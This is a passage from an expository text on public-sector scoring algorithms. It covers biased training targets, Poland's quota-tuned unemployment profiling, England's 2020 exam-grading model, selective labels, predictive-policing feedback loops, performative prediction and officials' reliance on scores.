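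Suppose two districts each have 100 released people, 40 of whom reoffend. Police patrol the first district heavily and arrest half of the reoffenders there, but they arrest only a quarter in the second. No one is wrongly arrested, so f is zero. The records then show 20 rearrests in the first district and 10 in the second. A score that assigns 20% to everyone in the first district and 10% to everyone in the second is perfectly calibrated to rearrest. Its AUC for rearrest is 0.60, which is better than guessing. Its AUC for actual reoffending is 0.5, because people in the two districts are equally likely to reoffend.

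The example assumes that people in both districts reoffend at the same rate, which may be false in a real city. If 40% reoffended in the first district and 20% in the second, and police caught half of them in both, the rearrest figures would be the same as in the example, but the score would be informative. Rearrest data alone are not enough to tell these two cases apart. That would require separate evidence about how likely an offender is to be caught in each district.

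Fraud findings have the same weakness, and wrong entries make it worse. Suppose 10% of the benefit office's claimants are dishonest, with the same rate among those with regular and irregular hours, and investigators catch 90% of the dishonest claimants in each group. Investigators also wrongly record fraud against 10% of honest claimants with irregular hours, who often misread the form as the cleaner did, and against 1% of honest claimants with regular hours. They then record fraud against 18% of claimants with irregular hours (9% correctly and 9% wrongly) and 9.9% of those with regular hours. A score fitted to these findings treats irregular hours as nearly doubling the risk of fraud. It passes every test against the archive, even though half the fraud findings against claimants with irregular hours are wrong.

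The office has one advantage over the police here, because tribunals overturn some of its wrong findings. It could therefore use the outcome after appeal as the model's target. In the trial year, that would have removed four of the ten mistakes among flagged claims. The other six people never appealed, so the model would still be trained on their files as cases of fraud.

### Sorting the unemployed into fixed shares

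Poland's job centres used a score whose designers had no target variable. In 2012, when work on the score began, more than two million Poles were registered as unemployed. About 90% of them belonged to groups that the law gave priority for help such as training or subsidised work, but in 2011 fewer than 13% had received any. The labour ministry could not tell job centres whom to choose, because they had belonged to local government since 2000, but it could propose legislation and supply their software.

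From 2014 the software sorted every unemployed person into one of three "profiles of assistance". People in profile I got help finding vacancies and, where justified, a few other services. People in profile II had access to the full range of programmes and had duties to cooperate. People in profile III did not have to look for work, but they had no right to the regular programmes, and the special programmes open to them hardly existed in practice.

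The profile came from 24 questions. Eight used information already in the system, such as age, sex and education. A caseworker asked the other sixteen in an interview and picked the answers from fixed lists. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 possible answers, according to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG. Each answer or combination of answers carried between zero and eight points, and more points meant the person seemed harder to employ. The software added the points into two totals, distance from the labour market and readiness to enter it, multiplied them by coefficients and compared the result with cut-offs. The caseworker could choose a different profile but rarely did.

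The law was more flexible than the score. The statute required job centres to give help appropriate to each person's needs. A ministerial regulation listed fifteen factors to consider and left job centres to judge how much each one mattered in a given case. One factor was a person's "reasons" for registering, but the questionnaire accepted only one main reason. Some answers, such as registering to get health insurance, counted against people even though the law entitled them to that insurance. Another factor was readiness to adapt to the labour market. Willingness to work without a contract counted as a good sign, although Polish labour law requires a written contract.

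Officials from the ministry and the job centres agreed on the questions and the first set of points through discussion, without statistical analysis. After a pilot in 24 job centres in 2013, a statistician adjusted the formula. An internal ministry report from that year set the aim of bringing the three profiles as close as possible to 20%, 60% and 20% of the unemployed, citing practical, economic and strategic reasons. Nobody tested whether the profiles matched what people needed, or estimated their chances of finding work. The first version of the formula was ready in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the statute it was supposed to apply.

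In 2015 the ministry changed the formula again to produce a split of 15–70–15. By its own estimate, this affected the profile of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. Parliament had no say in the change, and the public did not know about it. A woman just inside profile III under the old formula could have moved to profile II under the new one, and gained the right to apply for training, without any change in her needs.

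Hitting the planned shares is no evidence that a score works. Officials could rank the unemployed by house number, split the list at 20% and 80%, and also get 20–60–20. Poland did not hit its planned shares. HIIG put the actual shares at 2%, 65% and 33%, so about a third of the unemployed were in the profile that received almost no help, roughly twice as many as the later plan allowed. One likely reason is that the designers set the cut-offs using pilot data and the people profiled later gave different answers. Caseworkers also sometimes chose answers with a particular profile in mind.

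The ministry did have to ration. An agency that can pay for only a limited number of places needs a cut-off, and setting it by budget does not in itself corrupt the score. But *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows that when agencies serve the highest-ranked category first, the position of the cut-off affects groups differently. Suppose the high-need category contains 80 people from towns and 20 from villages, and the low-need category contains 20 from towns and 80 from villages. With 150 places, everyone in the first category and half of the second get help, which is 90% of townspeople and 60% of villagers. With 100 places, only 80% of townspeople and 20% of villagers get help. The ratio between the groups rises from 1.5 to 4, although the agency has classified everybody correctly and favours nobody within a category.

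A budget is a political choice about who goes without. When a budget sets the cut-off on a score that measures need, the agency can still tell a person how great her need is and at what score the money ran out. The Polish ministry instead adjusted the measurement, so the result of rationing looked like a finding about the person.

The ministry also kept the points secret, arguing that unemployed people would change their answers to get the profile they wanted. This was a guard against the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, but the gap between the formula and the law came from the ministry's own design. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, obtained the scoring rules only after an administrative court ruled that they were public information.

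Poland's Ombudsman then took the law to the Constitutional Tribunal, objecting among other things that it gave people no adequate way to contest a profile. In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the judges found a breach of the constitution on narrower grounds, because the minister had decided by regulation which personal data the job centres would use, and only a statute could do that. They also observed that the questionnaire changed the factors in the regulation rather than just repeating them. In a separate unanimous order, the Tribunal told parliament and the minister that they needed to close legal gaps in the procedure for setting profiles.

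The government withdrew profiling in 2019. Flaszyńska (2020) attributes this mainly to the ruling and to an evaluation in the job centres. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that 44% of staff in that evaluation called the tool useless in their daily work. The breach the judges found did not concern the planned shares. Parliament could have remedied it by copying the list of data into the statute, and the formula could have kept sorting people to a quota.

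### England's school grades in 2020

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, also adjusted individual results to fit a distribution, but it had a better reason and published its method in detail. In March 2020 the pandemic led the government to cancel the summer exams, including A levels, which most English students need for university. The education secretary directed Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that grades followed a similar profile to those of earlier years.

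Teachers sent in a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why the regulator did not simply use the teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so students with cautious teachers would have lost out.

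Ofqual's model started with a school's grades in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted them for how well this year's students had done in earlier exams, compared with their predecessors. The core calculation amounts to P = c + r(q − p), where P is the predicted share of students at a given grade or above and c is the school's past share. The shares that national data would predict for this year's students and for the earlier ones are q and p, and r is the proportion of students whose earlier results are known.

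In one of Ofqual's illustrations, 17 of a school's 89 past students had an A or A*, so c is 19.1%. If q is 25%, p is 22% and all the earlier results are known, the prediction is 19.1 + 25 − 22 = 22.1%. In a class of 30, the teacher's six or seven highest-ranked students would then get an A or A*. Ofqual made further adjustments at national level, but it did not use teachers' own grades for large classes. If nobody at the school had earned an A* in three years and the new class had no better earlier results, the core calculation predicted no A* for anyone, however good the best student was. In July, Ofqual had assured schools in *Reflections on the summer symposium* (2020) that there would be no blanket adjustment. This was true, since the adjustment varied by school.

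The model produced the distribution the minister wanted, with a small increase. Among students who took three A levels, the share with either three As or at least one A* was 19.8% in 2017, 18.8% in 2018, 17.9% in 2019 and 19.5% in 2020. Although these figures were steady, Ofqual had lowered about 281,000 of the 718,276 grades that teachers submitted, or 39.1%. It lowered 35.6% of all submitted grades by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. It raised 2.2% and left 58.7% unchanged.

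Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) presents the same results more favourably, reporting that 96.4% of final grades matched the teacher's grade or were within one grade of it. Almost all of the lowered grades count as successes on this measure, although one grade can decide whether a student gets a university place.

Ofqual estimated the model's accuracy by having it predict the 2019 grades and comparing its predictions with the real ones. Excluding schools with fewer than ten students in the subject, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Exact matches were much less common, ranging from 27% in Italian to 68% in history, with 61% in mathematics, the largest subject. The test ranked students by their actual 2019 exam marks, whereas the model had to use teachers' rankings in 2020, so the test left out any error in those rankings. But it also left out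 the special treatment that Ofqual later gave to small classes, so its accuracy estimates were probably too low in some subjects.

Ofqual pointed out that ordinary exams are unreliable too. The chance that an examiner's marking leads to the same grade as a senior examiner's falls in a similar range. The comparison is fair for average accuracy, but a marking error concerns work the student did, and another examiner can reread the script.

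The evidence on unfairness between groups is mixed. Ofqual found no sign that the process had introduced bias. According to Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020), the reductions were similar overall for richer and poorer students, larger for richer ones at A and A*, and larger for poorer ones at lower grades. However, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Class size probably explains part of the difference. No statistical model can predict reliably for a handful of students, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' generous grades for small classes.

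The distribution of grades was also more informative in England than in Poland. The abilities of a national year group rarely change much from one year to the next, so a sudden jump in top grades is good evidence that grades are too high. It doesn't show which students' grades are too high, because the national figures would have been the same if the top grades had gone to different students.

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The decision to use the teachers' grades after all came four days later, and Ofqual's *Guide to GCSE results for England, 2020* (2020) confirms that students got the higher of their two grades. As a result, at least 37.7% of A-level grades were A or above, compared with 27.6% under the model. The reversal gave up the stable distribution without making individual grades reliable. In the research Ofqual had reviewed, about half of teachers' estimates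 were accurate, a third too high and a sixth too low. In many subjects, the model may have predicted the exact grade at least as often as the teachers did.

### How far a better target helps

Obermeyer and colleagues are optimistic about repair. They took their results to the tool's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients nationwide. Black patients there had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the model and its inputs but changed its target from future cost to an index that combined health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, and required no new statistical technique or data.

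This is strong evidence that a score built on official records can be fixed. The benefit office could similarly have a second investigator re-examine a sample of fraud findings, then fit the score to the corrected entries. The Polish ministry could have used records of who had found work and how long it took, as designers of such systems usually do. Those records would have been a real but incomplete measurement, because people with poor prospects don't always gain the most from a course. In England in 2020, the right target was known, but the exams that would have recorded it never took place.

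A better target can only be something that a file could contain. The file for each old claim records whether it was judged fraudulent, rightly or wrongly, but not whether the office gave the claimant a reason she could understand and dispute. The office could add that record by having reviewers grade old decision letters, which would show managers how often the reasons were poor. But the grades couldn't serve as a target for a score that ranks claimants, because the quality of a reason depends on what an official writes after seeing the score, not on the claimant.

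A hearing is also valuable partly because the claimant can supply information the office doesn't have. The formula uses the facts x in the file, which don't include the cleaner's explanation that she misread the form until someone asks her. Changing the target improves what the office can infer from x but adds no information to x. Even if the office added a box for explanations, the model would have to treat hers like similar ones in the past, while a tribunal can question her and decide whether to believe her.

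When designers tune a score to match a distribution, an honest explanation of one person's score has to refer to that distribution. A Polish caseworker explaining why someone was placed in profile III would have had to mention that the ministry wanted about a fifth of the unemployed there. A teacher in England explaining a lowered grade would have had to talk about students who had sat the exam at the same school in earlier years. The person being scored could not answer either explanation with facts about herself. Nobody can check whether students in the summer of 2020 received the grades they would have earned, though if they did, someone who cares only about outcomes could say that the explanation doesn't matter. Ofqual acknowledged that some students would believe they could have done better in an exam, added, "We will never know," and offered them an exam in the autumn.

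## How acting on a score makes it look right

In England in 2020, the true outcome was missing for every student because nobody sat the exams. In most public scoring, it is missing only for some people, and the agency's own decisions determine which ones. Those decisions can also change the outcomes, for instance when an office withdraws help from people it expects to fail. So when an agency tests a score on records made after the score came into use, those records partly reflect the agency's own decisions.

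### Outcomes that nobody records

A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where "label" means the target variable. Released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, so a score tested only on them may perform quite differently on the rest. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives a parallel from child welfare, where an agency sees some outcomes, such as foster care placement, only for the cases it chose to investigate.

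The missing records hide only one kind of error. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls helping a company compare software with the loan officers who decided its small loans. If an officer had approved an application that the software would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. If the officer had refused an application that the software would have approved, there was no repayment record. The company could therefore see unpaid loans, which cost it money, but not refusals of people who would have repaid, which hurt the applicants. Similarly, a court can count released defendants who disappear but not detained ones who would have come back. An agency that corrects only the errors it can see will tend to become stricter.

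In fraud investigation, the lenient errors (frauds the score fails to flag) disappear from the records. Suppose the claims in the year after the benefit office's trial are identical to those in the trial, but investigators open only the 100 flagged files and so miss 60 of the 100 frauds. The database needs an entry for every claim, so someone enters "no fraud" for the other 900, including the 60 missed frauds.

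| | All files opened | Unopened files entered as "no fraud" |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds on record | 100 | 40 |
| Hit rate among flagged claims | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 94% |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.97 |

AUC jumps even though the score and the claimants have not changed, because every recorded fraud now has the highest possible score. It outranks 900 of the 960 files without recorded fraud and ties with the other 60. Calibration gets worse at first, because claims scored at 10% and 4% have no recorded fraud. But a statistician who refits the model to these records will get scores of 40%, 0% and 0%, which match the records exactly. An office that leaves the entries for unopened files blank avoids these misleadingly good figures, but then it has little besides the hit rate to judge the score by, and the hit rate would stay at 40% even if fraud doubled among the lowest-scored claims.

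The office also may not learn more over time. Suppose 20% of a certain type of claim is fraudulent. There is a one-in-three chance that the first five such files contain no fraud, and a model fitted to those five may rank the type so low that nobody opens a sixth. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) study this problem in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* for insurers, who typically investigate the claims with the highest predicted risk. In their simulations, this practice could keep the model from ever arriving at the true fraud rates. Choosing claims at random, with higher odds for riskier ones, appeared to solve the problem, although they only conjecture the general conditions under which it would. This method requires investigating some claims that an insurer following the score would skip.

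Statisticians can try to fill in a missing outcome from similar cases, but officials often know things that aren't in the file. A judge may release one of two defendants with identical records because his sister has come to court and promised to bring him back. His return is then weak evidence that the other man would have returned. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that the data in such cases give only a range for how well an algorithm would do, unless one adds assumptions about how officials choose. D'Amour explains how wide that range can be. If officials refused eight of every 100 applicants whom the software would have approved, anywhere from none to all of those eight might have repaid.

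Rambachan and Roth's *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that selective records can reverse the prejudice of the people who made them. Suppose police stop 1,000 drivers from each of two groups. They search 200 from the first group on weak suspicion and find contraband on 20. They search 50 from the second on strong suspicion and find it on 15. A model fitted only to the searched drivers gives the first group a risk of 10% and the second 30%, so it favours the group that the police treated more harshly. The reversal depends on fitting the model only to people whose outcome is known, and on recording that outcome without bias. If the police record every unsearched driver as clean, the rates become 2% and 1.5%, and the first group looks riskier.

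### Patrols and the records they produce

Police records depend on where officers go, and some cities use those records to decide where to send officers next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn. One officer covers two districts, north and south. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in the north and a black ball for each one in the south. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. Crime is equally common in both districts, so the officer has the same chance of finding a crime in either, say 10%. Each time the officer finds one, they add a ball of that district's colour.

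Suppose the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones. Of the next 100 patrols, about 60 will go north and find six crimes, while 40 go south and find four. The record then shows 60% of crime in the north, matching the forecast. Chance can shift this split early on, and the shift then tends to persist. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting numbers. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols.

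An analyst who compared the forecasts with new crime records would find that they matched at any of these splits. If 80% of the balls are red, 80% of patrols go north and about 80% of new records come from there. The police could detect the mistake from their own figures, because dividing crimes by patrols gives 10% in both districts. The loop arises from counting crimes without counting how often anyone looked. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding more of the discovered crimes from whichever district the police visit more. In their simulations, this moved the forecasts towards the true shares.

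Small differences in crime produce a more extreme result. If a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in the north and 11% in the south, the urn model eventually sends every patrol south. Ensign and colleagues take the goal to be patrols in proportion to crime, which would put about 48 of every 100 in the north. A police chief who wanted only to find as many crimes as possible might be content, since the hit rate rises from 10.5 to 11 finds per 100 patrols. But the north's crime, almost half the total, goes unrecorded.

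The researchers also ran the model with data from Oakland, California, that Lum and Isaac had assembled for an earlier study. The two districts with the most recorded drug incidents started with 609 and 379 balls. Estimates of drug use, based on public health data, implied that the busier district should get 56.7% of patrols, but in the simulation its share rose to 100%. When the researchers simulated a year of PredPol, a commercial forecasting product, the split varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which covers Baltimore, also found that patrols were less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day.

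In these urns, all the records come from patrols, but residents also report crimes, regardless of where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues conclude that such reports weaken the loop without removing it. Under their formula, the busier Oakland district eventually gets about 60% of patrols if reports and patrol finds count equally, which is close to the correct 56.7%. It gets about 78% if reports make up only a tenth of the weight. The danger is therefore greatest for offences such as drug use, where there is often no victim to call the police, and may be slight for burglary.

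That reassurance depends on residents everywhere being equally willing to report crime, which Ensign and colleagues assume but doubt. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, those sent in response to a high forecast will prevent some of the predicted crime, and the district that gets the most officers may begin to look safer.

### Withdrawing help from people expected to fail

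The decisions described so far affect only what the agency records. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues study decisions that change what happens to people. In their opening example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it builds a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only those with the best prospects. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the patients it was helping, and they die sooner, as the model predicted.

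The same thing can happen in a job centre. Suppose it has 100 clients in group A and 100 in group B, and all of them get a personal adviser. Within six months, 50 people in A and 70 in B find work. A score fitted to these records gives everyone in A a 50% chance and everyone in B a 70% chance. Pairing each client who found work with each client who did not gives 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs. The score ranks 70 × 50 = 3,500 of them correctly, and 4,600 are ties within a group. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600, or about 0.60.

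The centre now has to save money and keeps advisers only for clients who score above 60%. Nothing changes for group B. Without advisers, only 30 people in group A find work, 20 fewer than before. The score now ranks 70 × 70 = 4,900 of 10,000 pairs correctly and ties on 4,200. Its AUC rises to 0.70, so it is now better at predicting who will find work.

There was only enough money for 100 advisory places, so some people had to go without. But the score measures how likely people are to succeed with an adviser, not how much difference the adviser makes. Suppose 65 people in B would have found work without an adviser.

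| Who gets an adviser | A in work | B in work | Total | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 | 70 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Only B | 30 | 70 | 100 | 0.70 |
| Only A | 50 | 65 | 115 | 0.58 |

The AUC is lowest when the 100 places go to group A, which is their best use. No threshold on predicted success would select A over B, since A has the lower score. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because people with high predicted success had good results, but the adviser was not the reason. The centre could not have found the error in its records, as nobody in B has ever gone without an adviser.

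Austria's employment service developed a related system that predicts how likely people are to find work soon and sorts them into low, moderate and high prospects (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2023, *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers*). The rationale for concentrating support on the middle group is that a little help there should achieve the most. This is a claim about the effect of help, which a prediction of who finds work cannot confirm.

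### What a change in accuracy can mean

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model and its threshold self-fulfilling if the model's AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, and harmful if some group has worse outcomes than under the earlier policy. They consider a model with one yes-or-no feature, such as membership of group A or B, and a treatment that people either get or do not. They assume that the mix of groups stays the same and that the agency, which used to treat everyone or no one, now treats only people who score above the threshold.

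The main theorem is that, under these assumptions, a sizeable set of models is both harmful and self-fulfilling. When the predicted outcome is good and treatment never reduces anyone's chances of it, every such model is self-fulfilling. If the agency used to treat everyone, the model is also harmful whenever the treatment was helping the group that loses it. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on the old data, so a better validation study beforehand offers no protection. In numerical experiments with treatment effects of ordinary size, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1.

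Only one group's treatment changes, so AUC can change for only one reason. In the job centre, B's results stay the same, so the gap between the groups can widen only if A does worse. Similar reasoning applies to the other cases.

| Predicted outcome | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and people likely to have it get the treatment | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
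| Good, and people likely to have it get the treatment | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad, and people at high risk get the treatment | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad, and people at high risk get the treatment | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

A rise in AUC is thus a bad sign in half the rows and a good sign in the other half, so an agency that knows only that its AUC has risen cannot tell which it is.

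The bottom row includes a common kind of public programme, in which a useful score looks less accurate because acting on it worked. Suppose a council has two groups of 100 tenants. Without help, ten households in one group and 30 in the other would lose their homes, and a score predicts those rates. The council sends debt advisers to everyone who scores above 20%, and evictions in the high-risk group fall to 15, half the number predicted. The AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56. A reviewer who looked only at accuracy might recommend scrapping the score, and 15 more households would then lose their homes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this case "beneficial self-defeating".

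Calibration seems to offer a better warning. In the job centre, the score still gives group A a 50% chance of finding work, but only 30% do. A second theorem generalises this. If a model is calibrated on the old data and stays calibrated after the agency starts to act on it, then for each group either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. The group's score is the same before and after, and it matches the observed rate both times, so the rate cannot have changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. An agency with a tight budget could disagree, because withdrawing a programme that did not help saves money.

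The theorem applies to a model that stays unchanged, but agencies often respond to poor calibration by retraining the model on newer data. The retrained job-centre score gives A a 30% chance and B a 70% chance. It is perfectly calibrated, its AUC is 0.70, and A is still below the threshold. The gap between 50% and 30% was the only sign of the problem in the accuracy figures, and retraining has removed it. The centre could still notice that 100 clients found work instead of 120, but a recession could also explain that drop, which is why van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a randomised trial.

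It is uncertain how far these results apply to public offices. Job centres rarely treated everybody alike before they had a score, because caseworkers used their own judgement. If several groups gain or lose help at once, a rise in AUC can have several causes, and the table no longer applies. Real scores also use many features, and different kinds of people can get the same score. Suppose group A loses its advisers. Half the group falls from 60% to 40%, while the other half, freed from pointless appointments, rises from 40% to 60%. The group average stays at 50% and the score stays calibrated, although the change matters a great deal to individuals. The theorems establish that accuracy and benefit can move in opposite directions in a simple and plausible setting, but not how often this happens.

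There is little field evidence on whether scoring systems improve outcomes, partly because agencies seldom collect it. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe that most such systems are judged by predictive accuracy and that nobody is answerable for whether they improve outcomes. The results they cite from education are mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested little or no effect. If a school responds to a dropout warning and its help works, the student stays and the prediction turns out to be wrong. A warning system that stays accurate year after year may therefore be one that nobody acts on effectively.

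### Retraining until nothing changes

Economists worried about predictions that affect their own outcomes long before computers made them routine. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a forecast can still come true when people act on it. Let R(p) be the outcome when people act on the prediction p. If R has no jumps, there is at least one prediction for which R(p) = p.

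In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extended this idea to models that make a separate prediction for each person. They call a model performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on the data produced by using that model. Retraining a stable model on this data gives back the same model. The job centre's second score is stable. It predicts that 30% of group A will find work, so group A gets no advisers, and 30% find work. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because nothing in the new data contradicts the models.

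More than one stable model can exist for the same people and the same rule. Suppose the job centre's threshold had been 40% instead of 60%. If the model is first trained on the original records, it scores A at 50% and B at 70%, so everyone keeps an adviser and 120 people find work each round. If it is first trained on records made after a temporary cut in advisers for A, it scores A at 30%, so A gets no advisers and 100 people find work each round. Both models are perfectly calibrated, and retraining will never move the centre from the second to the first.

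Looking for the model with the smallest error would not help either. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if its error, measured on the data it produces, is lower than any other model's error on the data that model produces. In the job centre, the average squared error is 0.23 when everyone has an adviser and 0.21 when A has none, because a 30% chance of finding work is easier to predict than a 50% chance. The performatively optimal model is therefore the one that leaves 20 more people unemployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which reduces error by fitting the model to the world as it is, from steering, which reduces error by pushing the world into a state that is easier to predict. An agency that tries only to reduce error can steer without intending to.

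Retraining a score is not guaranteed to make it stable. If the council retrains its eviction score after the advisers' visits have reduced evictions, the high-risk group's score falls to 15%, below the threshold, and the visits stop. Evictions return to 30%, the visits resume after the next retraining, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the outcome is always 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

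The main theorem gives conditions under which retraining converges. Let ε be the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. Let β measure how strongly the error function responds to changes in the data, and γ how sharply it curves around its minimum. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges on a single stable model, but it may never converge if any of the theorem's conditions fails.

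Suppose the council replaces its threshold with visits in proportion to the score, so that the eviction rate is 30% minus half the predicted rate. For squared error β/γ is 1, so each retraining halves the prediction's distance from its stable value. Starting from a prediction of 30%, retraining gives 15%, then 22.5%, then 18.75%, and converges to 20%. There the score is perfectly calibrated, and 20 of the 100 households lose their homes. If the council had kept the original score of 30%, the prediction would have been twice the actual rate every year, but only 15 households would have been evicted. Keeping that score would have required more visits, but the council never decided to cut them. They fell because it updated the model.

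Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close to each other when predictions have little influence on the data, again under conditions on the error function. When a score barely affects anyone, ordinary retraining therefore produces a model that predicts nearly as well as the best available one. This is reassuring for a weather service, but less so for an agency that uses scores to change what happens.

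These results assume that the agency sees everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong when it sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. All the loan applicants would repay, but 90% are of one type and 10% of another. The model has a single weight, which cannot be negative. Increasing it raises the predicted chance of repayment for the small group and lowers it for the large one. With complete records, the best weight is zero, and everyone gets a loan. But if the lender starts with any positive weight, only the small group gets loans. They all repay, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model gives the small group a 95% chance of repaying and the large group 5%, and the lender's records contain no defaults.

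The example is deliberately extreme, and nobody's behaviour changes in it. Valdrighi and colleagues also propose a repair that assumes the worst about refused applicants, within known limits. In simulated lending, it performed almost as well as retraining with complete records. Its guarantee is weaker when little is known about the people refused, because the limits are then looser.

A feedback loop does not always widen the gap between groups. Scher and colleagues simulated an employment service that keeps retraining on its own records, in a population where one group has lower average skills. When the model used group membership as a predictor, the skills gap among jobseekers narrowed under every way of allocating help they tried. The gap also narrowed when employers were biased towards the advantaged group, the model ignored group membership, and only people with good prospects got help.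 That narrowing was misleading, because the most skilled members of the advantaged group had found work and left the register, which lowered the average of those who remained. The effect disappeared when the service stopped temporarily holding low-prospect clients back from the job market.

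## How officials come to follow the score

In the examples of self-fulfilling scores, the agencies acted on every score automatically. Most public agencies show the recommendation to an official who can reject it, and the law often requires this. The official may know things that aren't in the file, such as how frightened a woman looked when she gave her statement. But the official also has to get through a queue of cases, answer to a manager and protect a career, and these pressures affect how often disagreeing seems worth the trouble.

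Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice even when there is good evidence against it. Agencies hope for selective reliance, in which officials follow a score except when it is wrong.

### Why agreeing is easier

In Polish job centres, caseworkers could accept the software's profile of an unemployed person without further work, but had to justify choosing a different one. The rule discourages careless or prejudiced changes, but it also presumes that the score is correct and makes disagreement slower. In a benefit office where each file gets six minutes, an official who spends twelve minutes justifying one override uses the time meant for two other claimants.

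Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that blame is just as lopsided. An official who overrides a score has to defend that choice alone, and if it ends badly, superiors and the press will ask why the official ignored the calculation. If the official follows a score that turns out to be wrong, the organisation tends to blame the protocol or ordinary statistical error. He draws on laws, audits and earlier research, and does not measure how often agencies punish either mistake.

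Unequal blame and extra work can lead officials to follow a recommendation they think is probably wrong. Suppose an official believes there is a probability q that the recommendation is wrong. Let F be the blame for following a wrong recommendation, V the blame for overriding a correct one, and k the extra work of any override. The official is better off overriding only if qF > (1 − q)V + k, or q > (V + k)/(F + V). With equal blame and no extra work, the official overrides whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. With F = 1, V = 4 and k = 0.5, q has to exceed 0.9, so an official who is 85% sure that the score is wrong will still follow it. This official has no exaggerated faith in computers, so training them to distrust software would not change the decision.

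There is some evidence that officials follow scores for protection from blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a software recommendation. Arni and Körtner's *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (2026) summarises Albright's explanation that judges follow the recommendations because doing so shields them from blame if a defendant reoffends. In Albright's data, recommendations of leniency made judges more lenient, so a score can also make an official more willing to risk a lenient decision.

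Officials who rarely decide unaided may gradually lose the ability to do so. The best evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using software that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the software, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before they began using it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed in the meantime, and looking for growths on a screen differs from judging whether a claimant is honest. Still, a public agency faces a similar danger, because the officials who are supposed to check the score may become worse at doing so while the score's accuracy stays the same.

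### Disagreement without a record

*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to study how Polish caseworkers supervised the profiling tool. Caseworkers were critical of the tool but corrected fewer than 4% of profiles. Some deliberately influenced the result through the answers they entered, so the low correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of automation bias.

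Suppose a caseworker thinks a man would benefit from a training course but expects the software to put him in profile III, where he would get almost no help. She can accept the profile, or overrule it and write a justification. She can also pick a different answer from the 22 options for his main obstacle to finding work, so that the software recommends profile II. If she does that and accepts the recommendation, the database records that she and the software agreed.

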